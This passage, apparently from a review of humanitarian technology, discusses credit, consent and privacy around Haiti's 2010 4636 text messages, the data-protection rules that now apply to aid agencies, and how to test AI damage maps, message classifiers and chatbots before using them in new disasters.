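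The 90% is Munro's own figure, and it depends on how he identified which volunteers were Haitian. On Jungle Light Speed, the 95% he often quotes is the share of messages that never passed through software run by international non-profits.

Later accounts mostly described the other 5%. USIP (2010), which Heinzelman and Waters wrote for the United States Institute of Peace, credits Ushahidi with providing a way to capture and share information directly from Haitians. Munro noted that it covers the software's origins in Kenya but not Samasource, FATEM or CrowdFlower. He accepted this as natural, because the institute had asked two people from the map team to write about Ushahidi. WMT11, which set researchers the task of translating the messages, described the translators only as "a group of volunteers".

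Munro's most serious example is a report by Internews, a media development organisation that ran an information service in Haiti. He found that its timeline was almost identical to the one on Mission 4636's website, including the headings, but did not cite it. Internews had added itself and removed the names of everyone who did not belong to an organisation, and therefore every Haitian in the original. Internews may not have intended to leave out Haitians in particular, since aid agencies usually describe events through organisations.

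Some of the people Munro criticised replied. The *Disaster Relief 2.0* researchers told him they regretted not being able to include more about Haitians. Meier denied that anyone in Boston had wanted to play down the diaspora. He had brought in Sabina Carlson to work with Haitians in the city, and hoped to hand control of the map to Haitians. In another post on iRevolutions, he credited thousands of Haitian Creole speakers with the translation. Munro had also made mistakes about credit. In an early talk he said Ushahidi had built the first translation page, not knowing that its developer had adapted Tim Schwartz's site.

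Munro also wrote that he had not seen a single volunteer complain about attribution, and the volunteers' own statements are about other things. Johanne Eliacin, who was living in northern California, wrote that reading people's cries for help had been painful, "a pain that made me feel Haitian". The people left out of the story may therefore not have minded as much as he did.

The omission still had practical consequences. Verity worried that next time "maybe nobody shows up", a reasonable fear about foreign volunteers looking for a project. Munro answered that most of the crowd came from the affected population and had no choice but to show up. An agency that misunderstands who did the work will also misjudge whom to pay. When an NGO with salaried staff wanted a manual translated for non-emergency work, one volunteer refused and offered to find someone in Haiti whom it could pay.

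### The messages as training data

Researchers then used the messages for a purpose nobody had in mind when the number opened. Besides the copies that went to Microsoft, Munro and Mission 4636 provided a set for the 2011 shared task. To get the data, researchers had to open an account on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and send their username to one of the organisers of WMT11. This was easy, but it meant that someone knew who had copies. The organisers relied on the researchers to find any personal details the organisers had missed, so strangers had to read those details before anyone could remove them.

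The task's description does not mention whether the senders consented. It claims that responders were "able to act on the vast majority of requests for help", but nobody had shown this, and the organisers themselves believed that the capacity to respond was very low. Anyone who had texted for food and received nothing could have corrected the claim.

Munro's position looks inconsistent at first, since he had opposed the public map. The two uses did differ, because the map showed names to anybody during the crisis, while the researchers received an edited copy a year later. But the senders had not heard of either use, so both would have failed the students' own test of whether people knew where their messages were going.

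Many senders would probably have agreed if asked. Better translation of Haitian Creole is useful to Haitians, and it is close to the reason volunteers read the texts. The organisers had everyone's phone number and could have sent one message explaining the plan and how to refuse. After the complaints about the broadcasts, they may have been reluctant to send another text that nobody had requested.

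Removing names is not enough either. The Delmas message mentions a house number, a church courtyard and a wife about to give birth, and a neighbour would recognise the family from these details. The CrowdFlower staff who quoted the message in a paper also printed the husband's name, though they may have changed it. Place names are harder to remove than personal names, because a translation system for emergencies has to learn to handle them. Replacing real house numbers with invented ones would have protected people with little effect on the training.

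Senders cannot easily withdraw their messages. Researchers have copied the data since 2011, and Robinson was still using them in 2025. A sender who wanted a text deleted would have to find out that it was in the collection, then contact everyone who had downloaded the data or trained a system on them.

### What the rules require now

Aid agencies have written far more rules since 2010. Meier worked with the mobile industry's disaster programme on a code of conduct for text messages, and with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in wars and keeps sensitive records about prisoners and separated families, on new crisis-mapping guidelines. The rules now cover most of what went wrong in Haiti, but they differ widely in whom they bind and what a person can do when an agency breaks them.

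The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN agencies and the main NGO networks, publishes common guidance on data responsibility, last revised in 2023. The ICRC has its own data protection rules and, since 2024, a policy on AI. NGOs based in the European Union must follow its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even when they work abroad. The SAFE AI project began in 2025 with British government funding. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, Humanitarian AI Advisory and the CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in disasters.

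| Rules | Main requirements | Whom they bind | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agency guidance on data responsibility | Assess the risks before handling data, agree on what to share, deal with incidents | Nobody by law; it advises UN agencies, NGOs and their partners | Use the agency's own complaints channel |
| ICRC data protection rules | Have a legitimate basis and a specific purpose, and inform people | ICRC staff | Ask to see, correct or delete data; complain to the ICRC's data protection office, then to an independent commission |
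| ICRC policy on AI | Use AI only where it serves a humanitarian purpose and the risks are acceptable; keep people responsible for decisions | ICRC staff | Use the data protection route if the tool handled personal data |
| GDPR | Have a legal basis, inform people, and limit important decisions made by software alone | Organisations based in the EU, including NGOs | Complain to a national regulator or go to court |
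| SAFE AI | Offers agencies a framework for governing and checking AI tools and for involving communities | Nobody; it is voluntary | Nothing beyond what the agency offers |

Few of these rules would have applied to the main participants of 2010. The Marines and the Coast Guard answered to the US government. The students, CrowdFlower and Microsoft were American and did not belong to any humanitarian organization. The rules would have covered OCHA, whose own rules now keep personal data off the Humanitarian Data Exchange, so the texts on the Boston map could not be published there today.

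The ICRC's handbook on data protection offers a way to resolve the dispute between Meier and Munro, because it gives little weight to consent in an emergency. People who need help are hardly free to refuse, and may not understand what they are agreeing to. An agency can often rely on the person's vital interests instead, while still explaining what it will do with the data. On this reasoning, the organisers needed no consent to pass the Delmas message to the Coast Guard. Publishing the family's details on a public website would have needed a separate justification. Saving the woman's life would not have been enough, because the Coast Guard already had the message.

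Suppose an aid agency opens a similar number today and uses software to sort the texts. A woman writes that she is in labour, the software files her message under "other", and nobody comes to help her.

- If a UN agency ran the service, she could complain to the agency. She could not normally sue, because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from national courts.
- If the ICRC ran it, she could ask for her record and have the error corrected. Its data commission deals with how the ICRC handles information, though, and it would be less clear what she could claim for the missing ambulance.
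- If a French charity ran it, she could complain to the French data protection regulator from Haiti. The EU's AI Act also treats software that sorts emergency calls as high-risk, but it is unclear whether this would cover a text line in Haiti.

UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims asked the UN for compensation, and it replied in 2013 that their claims were "not receivable". American courts then dismissed their lawsuit because of the UN's immunity, and in 2016 Ban Ki-moon apologised. Victims of an epidemic this deadly did not get a hearing, so people harmed by a wrongly sorted text message are unlikely to get one.

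Complaints about data usually come from outside investigators. In 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh whom the UN refugee agency had helped to register. Bangladesh had passed refugees' details to Myanmar, the country they had fled. All but one of the 24 said that staff had told them to register to receive aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. The agency said it had explained the purpose and asked for consent. As with the map in Boston, the organisation believed that people had agreed to a use of their data that they did not know about.

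The ICRC was more open about its own worst failure. In January 2022, it announced that hackers had accessed the records of more than 515,000 people, many separated from their families by war or disaster, and it set out to contact them. Its rules helped because it knew whose data it held and believed it had a duty to tell them.

Published complaints about aid agencies' AI tools are hard to find, and so are audits that trace a tool's mistakes to the people they affected. Some agencies let outside auditors check them against the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code that requires a safe way to complain, but those audits look at the whole organisation. Many agencies have not set rules for how their own staff use AI. In a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, most aid workers who replied used AI every week, but fewer than a quarter said their organisation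 had a formal policy on it.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tools work well. The woman whose message went under "other" would know only that nobody had come. A woman whose message the software had sorted correctly would know no more than that if the ambulance could not reach her. They would need the agency's records to tell the two cases apart, and neither would know to ask for them.

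## How can an AI tool be tested before it is used in a new disaster?

Software now does much of the work that volunteers did by hand in 2010. It marks damaged buildings on satellite images, sorts incoming messages and answers questions from people in the disaster area. Damage mapping has the longest record of real use with published results. Researchers have tested message sorting mostly in the laboratory, and published tests of chatbots that answered people during a disaster are hard to find.

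### Damage maps in 2025 and 2026

On Friday 28 March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar near the city of Mandalay. Cloud hid the city at first, and a satellite photographed the damage a few hours after the sky cleared. Fortune (2025) reported that the pictures reached the AI for Good Lab, Microsoft's philanthropic research group, almost 24 hours after the earthquake. The lab then built a new model for Mandalay alone, because it thought places, disasters and images differ too much for a standard model to work.

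The lab has since turned this way of working into free software called HASTE. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), who all work at the lab, describe how it works in *HASTE*. This is a different Robinson from the one who tested translation systems on the 4636 messages.

An analyst opens a satellite image taken after the disaster and outlines some damaged buildings, intact buildings and bare ground. The software trains a small model on that image alone and uses it to label every pixel. It then lays existing building outlines over the image and calculates what fraction of each building is labeled damaged. One round takes an hour or two. In a faster method, the analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, and the software scores all the others within seconds by how much they resemble the labeled ones.

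Before an agency publishes the map, the analyst can check it by labeling a separate sample of buildings by eye. The software then calculates recall (the share of damaged buildings that the map marked as damaged) and precision (the share of buildings marked as damaged that really were).

The lab ran this check after Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Around Black River, on the south coast, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings. Among the rest, recall was 96% and precision 82%. The lab estimated that 31,000 buildings were damaged, with a range of 26,000 to 37,000, or 62% of the buildings large enough to assess. That implies about 50,000 such buildings, more than the 45,000 that were free of cloud, so the estimate almost certainly includes buildings hidden by cloud. This is reasonable if the cloud covered a typical part of the area, but the estimate is too high if the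 cloud lay mostly over less damaged inland districts.

Aid groups used the map quickly. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) reports AI-assisted estimates that up to 76% of buildings in the storm-hit areas were damaged, including hospitals and clinics.

The lab and outside researchers have compared several of its maps with other evidence.

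| Disaster | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey earthquakes, 2023 (health facilities only) | Ground truth | 43% | Not given |
| Tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, 2023 | Ground truth | 80% | 86% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, 2025 | People reading satellite images | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | People reading satellite images | 86% | 71% |
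| Hurricane Melissa, St Elizabeth parish, 2025 | People reading aerial images | 76% | 91% |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | People reading satellite images | 97% | 79% |

The Turkish figure is the most worrying because the map missed more than half of the damaged health facilities. Part of the reason is that the software did not count rubble that fell outside a building's outline. Earthquakes also leave damage hidden under intact roofs, as in Port-au-Prince, while hurricanes often tear roofs off. Someone who checks a map against an image taken from above will miss the same hidden damage as the software. The 96% for Black River therefore measures agreement with an expert's reading of the image, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge.

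In Turkey, recall rose to 71% when the outside researchers assessed predictions by area instead of by building, but false alarms also rose. This suggests that such a map can be used to choose a neighbourhood, but not to decide whether a particular clinic is still standing.

The UN used its own tool in Jamaica, which UN Global Pulse, its data innovation office, had developed with Google. UNOSAT started using the tool in late 2025, and it scored more than 385,000 buildings after Hurricane Melissa. UNDP, the UN's development programme, used the maps to estimate within days that the storm had left more than 4.8 million tonnes of debris, and the prime minister cited the analysis in parliament.

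Analysts later compared the tool's results with damage assessments made by hand, and the two had an r² of 0.84 to 0.94. This score measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A map that showed exactly half the damage in every district would still score 1, although UN Global Pulse describes a score of 1 as meaning that the two sets are identical. Some of the similarity may also come from both maps showing more damage where there are more buildings, the problem Lum found with the text messages in Port-au-Prince. The score is good evidence that the tool picks out the right districts, but weaker evidence about how much damage there was.

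### Four estimates for Venezuela

On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela within a minute of each other. They had killed at least 2,595 people by 3 July. Several groups published AI or radar estimates of the damage within days.

NASA estimated from radar that 58,870 buildings were damaged or destroyed across the region. CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) rounded this down to 58,000. Zol FM (2026), a Spanish-language radio station, also reported NASA's warning that the product was preliminary and unvalidated. Microsoft used HASTE to map the coast of La Guaira state, just north of Caracas. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* gives results for each town from a model that compares images from before and after the earthquake.

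| Area | Who, and from what | Buildings assessed | Marked as damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | NASA, radar | Not given | 58,870 |
| La Guaira coast | Microsoft, satellite photographs | About 69,000 | 8,400 (12%) |
| Three towns on the same coast | Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, satellite photographs | 48,291 | 6,741 (14%) |
| Caracas | Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, satellite photographs | 157,252 | 13,827 (9%) |
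| Caracas | US university researchers, radar | Not given | None |

On the coast, Microsoft and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team marked similar shares of buildings as damaged. But more than three-quarters of the buildings the team marked had only minor damage, while Microsoft's map has a single category for damage. The shares could be similar even if the two maps marked quite different buildings.

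In Caracas, one system marked nearly 14,000 buildings and another marked none. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team warned that most of the damage there could not be seen from above because it was inside buildings or in weak lower floors. The team said its map could only help people decide where to look. Its model also needs images from both before and after the earthquake, so its maps cover only the places where the two overlap.

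ACAPS, an independent group that analyses humanitarian crises, advised readers in *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) to treat the satellite figures as a range and to trust them more where sources agree. This is sensible advice for comparing states, since every source put La Guaira first. It is less helpful for a building with a crushed ground floor, because the roof can look intact from above and several systems could all wrongly mark the building as undamaged.

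Volunteers checked some of the maps with MapSwipe, a phone app that shows people small squares of an image. Sharma reports in *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* that 600 people took part in four days. According to the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*, several volunteers marked each area "damaged" or "not sure", and the team accepted the damage if more than half chose "damaged".

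Volunteers saw only areas that at least one AI system had flagged, so they could catch false alarms but not damage that every system had missed. Missed damage is the more dangerous error for someone waiting for help. Adding a few hundred random squares that no system had flagged would have let volunteers look for it with little extra work. Sharma, who presented the team's lessons, acknowledged that several volunteers can make the same mistake and that remote checks need data from the field.

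### Why a tool does worse in a new disaster

A model learns from past disasters, and the next one will differ from them. The roofs may be tin instead of concrete, the damage may come from a flood instead of an earthquake, and the satellite images may be hazy or taken from another angle. This problem is called distribution shift, and it also made the Bible poor training data for translating text messages. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of work on damage mapping in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* and found that performance in unseen events and regions was still an open problem.

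Microsoft's approach of training on each new scene avoids much of this. The lab tested its faster method on images of earlier disasters, with labels for only 1% of the buildings, or a few dozen per disaster. Given one damaged and one intact building at random, the best versions gave the damaged one the higher score 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional model trained on the same 1%. But a newly trained model has no track record, so the lab has to repeat its check in every disaster. An agency can learn little from a good result in Jamaica about how well a new model will work in Madagascar.

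Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), of Texas A&M University, measured the loss directly with drone images in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*. They trained eight models on six disasters and tested them on four others. They scored the models with macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each grade of damage and then averages those scores, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The best model scored 0.554 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

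The team still used the model in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, where it graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. This was reasonable because members of the team inspected every result before it went to emergency managers. Two more problems appeared during use. Image sharpness varied about fifteenfold, and building outlines that did not line up with the images cut the model's performance by at least 39% until someone moved them.

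The team also trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies to use the system. They wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing software and forms, and asked only one question about how well the model had performed. An agency can't count on its users to demand a test, so it has to make someone responsible for testing.

A model can also score highly without having learned much. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examines models that judge a building partly by the buildings around it. This method works where whole streets have collapsed, but it can fail for one ruined house in an intact street. The researchers tested models on İslahiye, a Turkish town that was not in any model's training data. Of its 2,496 buildings, 176 were damaged or destroyed, and 75 of those stood among intact neighbours. A model that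 marked every building as intact would be right 93% of the time.

Messages also change from one disaster to the next. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study of health messages in six South Asian languages, in which language models were worse at judging urgency when people wrote in Latin letters instead of the usual script. People often type that way on phones, and Haitians in 2010 similarly shortened words and left out accents. A tool tested only on tidy sentences will probably do worse on real messages.

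The tool itself can also change, as Google's Somali translations did. Ticona and Anastasopoulos point out that companies update their online models without notice, whereas a model an agency has downloaded stays the same.

### When the correct answers disagree

Every test needs correct answers, and in damage mapping these usually come from people labelling images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) checked how much these labels depend on the image. They compared labels from drone and satellite images, made on the same damage scale, for 15,814 buildings photographed after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian.

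Damage labels based on drone and satellite images differed for 29% of the buildings, even when the researchers chose whichever satellite image agreed best with the drone. People saw less damage in the satellite images. Among buildings that looked slightly damaged in drone images, more looked undamaged than slightly damaged in satellite images. The two sources gave nearly the same count of destroyed buildings. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7% of the time, so careless labelling can't explain most of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels.

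Disagreement between damage labels limits what a test score can mean. A model that matched the satellite labels perfectly would still disagree with the drone labels for about three buildings in ten. Drone images are sharper, but neither source shows what an inspector would find inside, and the researchers had no inspection records to check the labels against. A count of destroyed buildings is therefore easier to trust than a division into minor and major damage.

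People have already lost their homes because of such errors. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on labels that people had given to drone images instead of visiting the buildings. According to a National Academies study that Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues cite, this led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

An earlier test of crowds on the same task took place in Haiti. After the earthquake of 14 August 2021, 116 volunteers used MapSwipe to compare drone photographs of the southern town of Les Cayes with older images. They covered 1,806 squares, each about 40 metres wide, in seven days, and at least seven people judged each square. Groß, Herfort and colleagues, who describe the test in *Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment*, then worked in pairs to grade every square again from sharper versions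 of the photographs.

The volunteers' best F1 score against these grades was 0.63, when the researchers counted a square as damaged if 35% of the volunteers thought so. Requiring a majority scored lower because it missed more damage. In Venezuela, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team required a majority. The images and the possible answers were different there, so 35% might not have been right either, but testing a small sample with known answers would have shown which threshold to use.

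Groß and colleagues also compared the volunteers with Copernicus, the European Union's emergency mapping service, whose experts had published a map from satellite images about 35 hours after the earthquake. The volunteers marked 640 squares as damaged and Copernicus marked 88, but only 54 squares appeared on both lists. Agreement between the two never rose above 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. An evaluator who treated the Copernicus map as the truth would have counted 586 of the volunteers' squares as false alarms. Groß and colleagues thought that Copernicus had probably missed much of the damage, because its images were far less sharp.

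### What a good score means for 1,000 messages

A language model can now translate a text message, choose a category and pick out the address in one step. Rating how urgent a message is carries the most risk, because a mistake can hide someone's call for help.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive after a flood and 50 are urgent. A classifier, software that sorts messages into categories, correctly flags 90% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others as urgent.

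| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The staff can now start with 140 messages instead of 1,000, but about two-thirds of those 140 are false alarms. The other 860 include messages from five people who need urgent help. The classifier labels 90% of the messages correctly. A program that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly, but it would find none of the people who need urgent help.

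When emergencies are rarer, a larger share of the alerts are false. In CrowdFlower's table of messages to 4636, only about 3% were emergencies. With 30 urgent messages in 1,000, the same classifier would give 27 true alerts and 97 false ones, so staff would open between four and five messages to find each emergency. The classifier's two percentages are the same as before, so an agency needs to know how common urgent messages are in its own queue.

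A second calculation shows how little a small test can prove. Microsoft's test set for Haitian Creole included 36 text messages. Suppose a new tool handles 36 messages without a serious error. A tool with a true error rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, because 0.92 to the power of 36 is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, then, the test rules out only error rates above about 8%, or 80 serious errors in every 1,000 messages.

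If a test finds no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of messages tested gives, as a rule of thumb, the highest serious-error rate that the test can't rule out. For 300 messages, that is about 1%. This works only if the test messages are a random sample of the ones the tool will process, so a test on English messages from Florida can't establish the error rate for Haitian Creole messages from Les Cayes.

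### Chatbots that answer people directly

A chatbot needs a stricter test than a sorting tool, because nobody checks its answers before they reach the person who asked. In 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that the World Health Organization's health chatbot had made up a list of clinic names and addresses in San Francisco. Someone in California could have looked for another clinic, but after an earthquake a person might carry an injured relative across a city to an address that does not exist.

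Language is also a problem because translation out of English is still weaker than translation into it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos suggest requiring a score above 40 on a variant of the translation metric BLEU before responders use translations to follow a situation, and above 50 before anyone uses them to communicate more broadly. The open models they tested scored below 30 for many African and Asian languages.

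Testers should ask a chatbot questions it can answer, as well as questions about closed clinics, blocked roads and services that have never existed. When it has no answer, a good chatbot tells the person so and gives them a way to reach a human. Testers also need to repeat the questions every day, since a correct answer about where to find water can be wrong by the next morning.

Until a chatbot has passed such a test in the local language, an agency can have it draft replies for staff to approve. The volunteers who replied to people in 2010 worked at about the pace this review would allow, and they noticed when a question made no sense.

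### A test that fits into a few hours

Before a disaster, an agency can choose its tool, write the instructions for it, recruit speakers of a high-risk country's languages and collect place names there. It can also run the tool on messages from earlier emergencies, if it has the right to use them. Once a disaster happens, the agency still needs to test whether the tool works on the new messages.

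Suppose the agency has five native speakers available on the first day, and that each needs about a minute to judge a message.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| First hour | Take 300 messages at random from the new queue, run the tool on them and hide its answers |
| Next two hours | Two native speakers judge each message separately, which makes 600 judgments, or two hours' work for each person |
| Fourth hour | Settle disagreements, compare the results with the tool's answers, and read every message it got badly wrong |
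| From then on | Run the tool beside the people, and let it affect the order of work only if it passes |

The speakers should know the area and judge the original messages, because if they read a machine translation, they will repeat its mistakes. Recording how often they disagree is also useful, since the tool can't be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

Place names need a separate check, because a tool can get the meaning right and still send help to the wrong street. Local people can write 50 addresses the way they would text them, with nicknames, landmarks and odd spellings. The tool has to keep "Delmas 33" as it is, recognise "Okay" as Les Cayes, and leave the location blank when it is unclear. Someone can fill in a blank with a phone call, but a wrong location could delay a vehicle by half a day.

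If 5% of messages are urgent, the 300 test messages will contain only about 15 urgent ones. Even if the tool catches all 15, its true catch rate could be as low as 82%. To show that it catches at least 90%, the tool would have to catch 29 urgent messages without a miss, so the agency would need to judge almost 600 messages. The speakers can add urgent messages of their own, or some from earlier disasters, but these are probably easier to catch than those from the new disaster.

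After the first test, the tool should therefore label messages alongside human workers, with responders acting on the workers' labels while someone compares the two sets. This delays nobody, because the workers are reading the queue anyway. The number of urgent messages in the comparison grows every hour.

Finally, the agency needs to agree in advance on a rule for when to switch the tool off. For example, a person could read 100 random messages from each batch of about 860 that the tool did not flag, and the agency could go back to reading everything in order if two or more are urgent. With the classifier in the example above, this rule would stop a working tool by mistake about one time in ten. If the tool were catching only half of the urgent messages, the rule would stop it about four times in five. A mistaken stop would mean a few hours of slower work, and one person can read the 100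 messages in less than two hours.

The rule should also name a person who can switch the tool off without needing approval. The organisers of 4636 had no power to stop the broadcasts that flooded their queue.

The same approach works for damage maps. A team can check 100 random buildings, including ones marked as intact, and ask people in the area to photograph or describe a few dozen of them from the street. These street-level reports matter most after an earthquake, for the reason seen in Caracas.

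### When waiting costs more than a mistake

One objection to testing is that people die while an agency runs its tests. People trapped under rubble rarely survive more than a few days, and responders may do much better with an imperfect map than with none.

Testing often adds little delay compared with other steps. In Myanmar, the satellite images arrived about a day after the earthquake, while Microsoft's labelling, training and checking together take an hour or two. In 2010, the 4636 number took about four days to open. An agency would usually save more time by preparing the phone number, the data agreements and the list of speakers beforehand than by skipping the test.

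The objection is strongest when a tool only changes the order in which people read messages. If the staff can read 60 messages an hour, reading the same 1,000 messages in the order they came takes almost 17 hours, and an urgent message waits a little over 8 hours on average. If the staff start with the 140 flagged messages, the 45 urgent ones among them wait just over an hour on average. The five urgent messages that the classifier missed wait about nine and a half hours, roughly an hour longer than they would have without it.

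Even a poor classifier that caught only half of the urgent messages would reduce the average wait to about five hours. As long as people still read every message, only a tool that is worse than guessing would make the average wait longer, so the agency can reasonably start using one after a very short test.

An average test result can hide a group that the tool makes worse off. Llama 3.2 rated the same gas leak as critical in English and not urgent in Amharic, so it would send Amharic reports of the leak to the back of a mixed queue. Until the agency has tested the tool in each language, it can keep a separate queue for each one and divide the staff who read the messages among them.

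The calculation changes if nobody reads the other 860 messages. The five people's messages are then never read, and with the poor classifier there are 25 such people. This could well happen, because an agency usually buys such a tool when it has too few readers. An agency should test a tool properly before using it to discard messages or letting a chatbot give medical advice or directions.

Testing should also come first when a decision is hard to undo and can wait. Decisions about the damaged houses in Lake Charles could have waited a week for an inspector to visit. A search team choosing between two collapsed streets on the second day cannot wait, and should use the untested map along with whatever the neighbours can tell them.

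An agency can act on an early figure in ways that it can change later. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) describes how the agency did this in Venezuela. Five days after the earthquake there, UNDP used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate that there were 1.2 million tonnes of rubble, and warned that people would have to check this on the ground. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had raised the figure to 2.1 million tonnes. The first estimate was good enough to show that the worst of the rubble was in La Guaira and to start planning there. But a government that had used it to sign contracts for trucks and dump sites would have ordered little more than half of what it needed.
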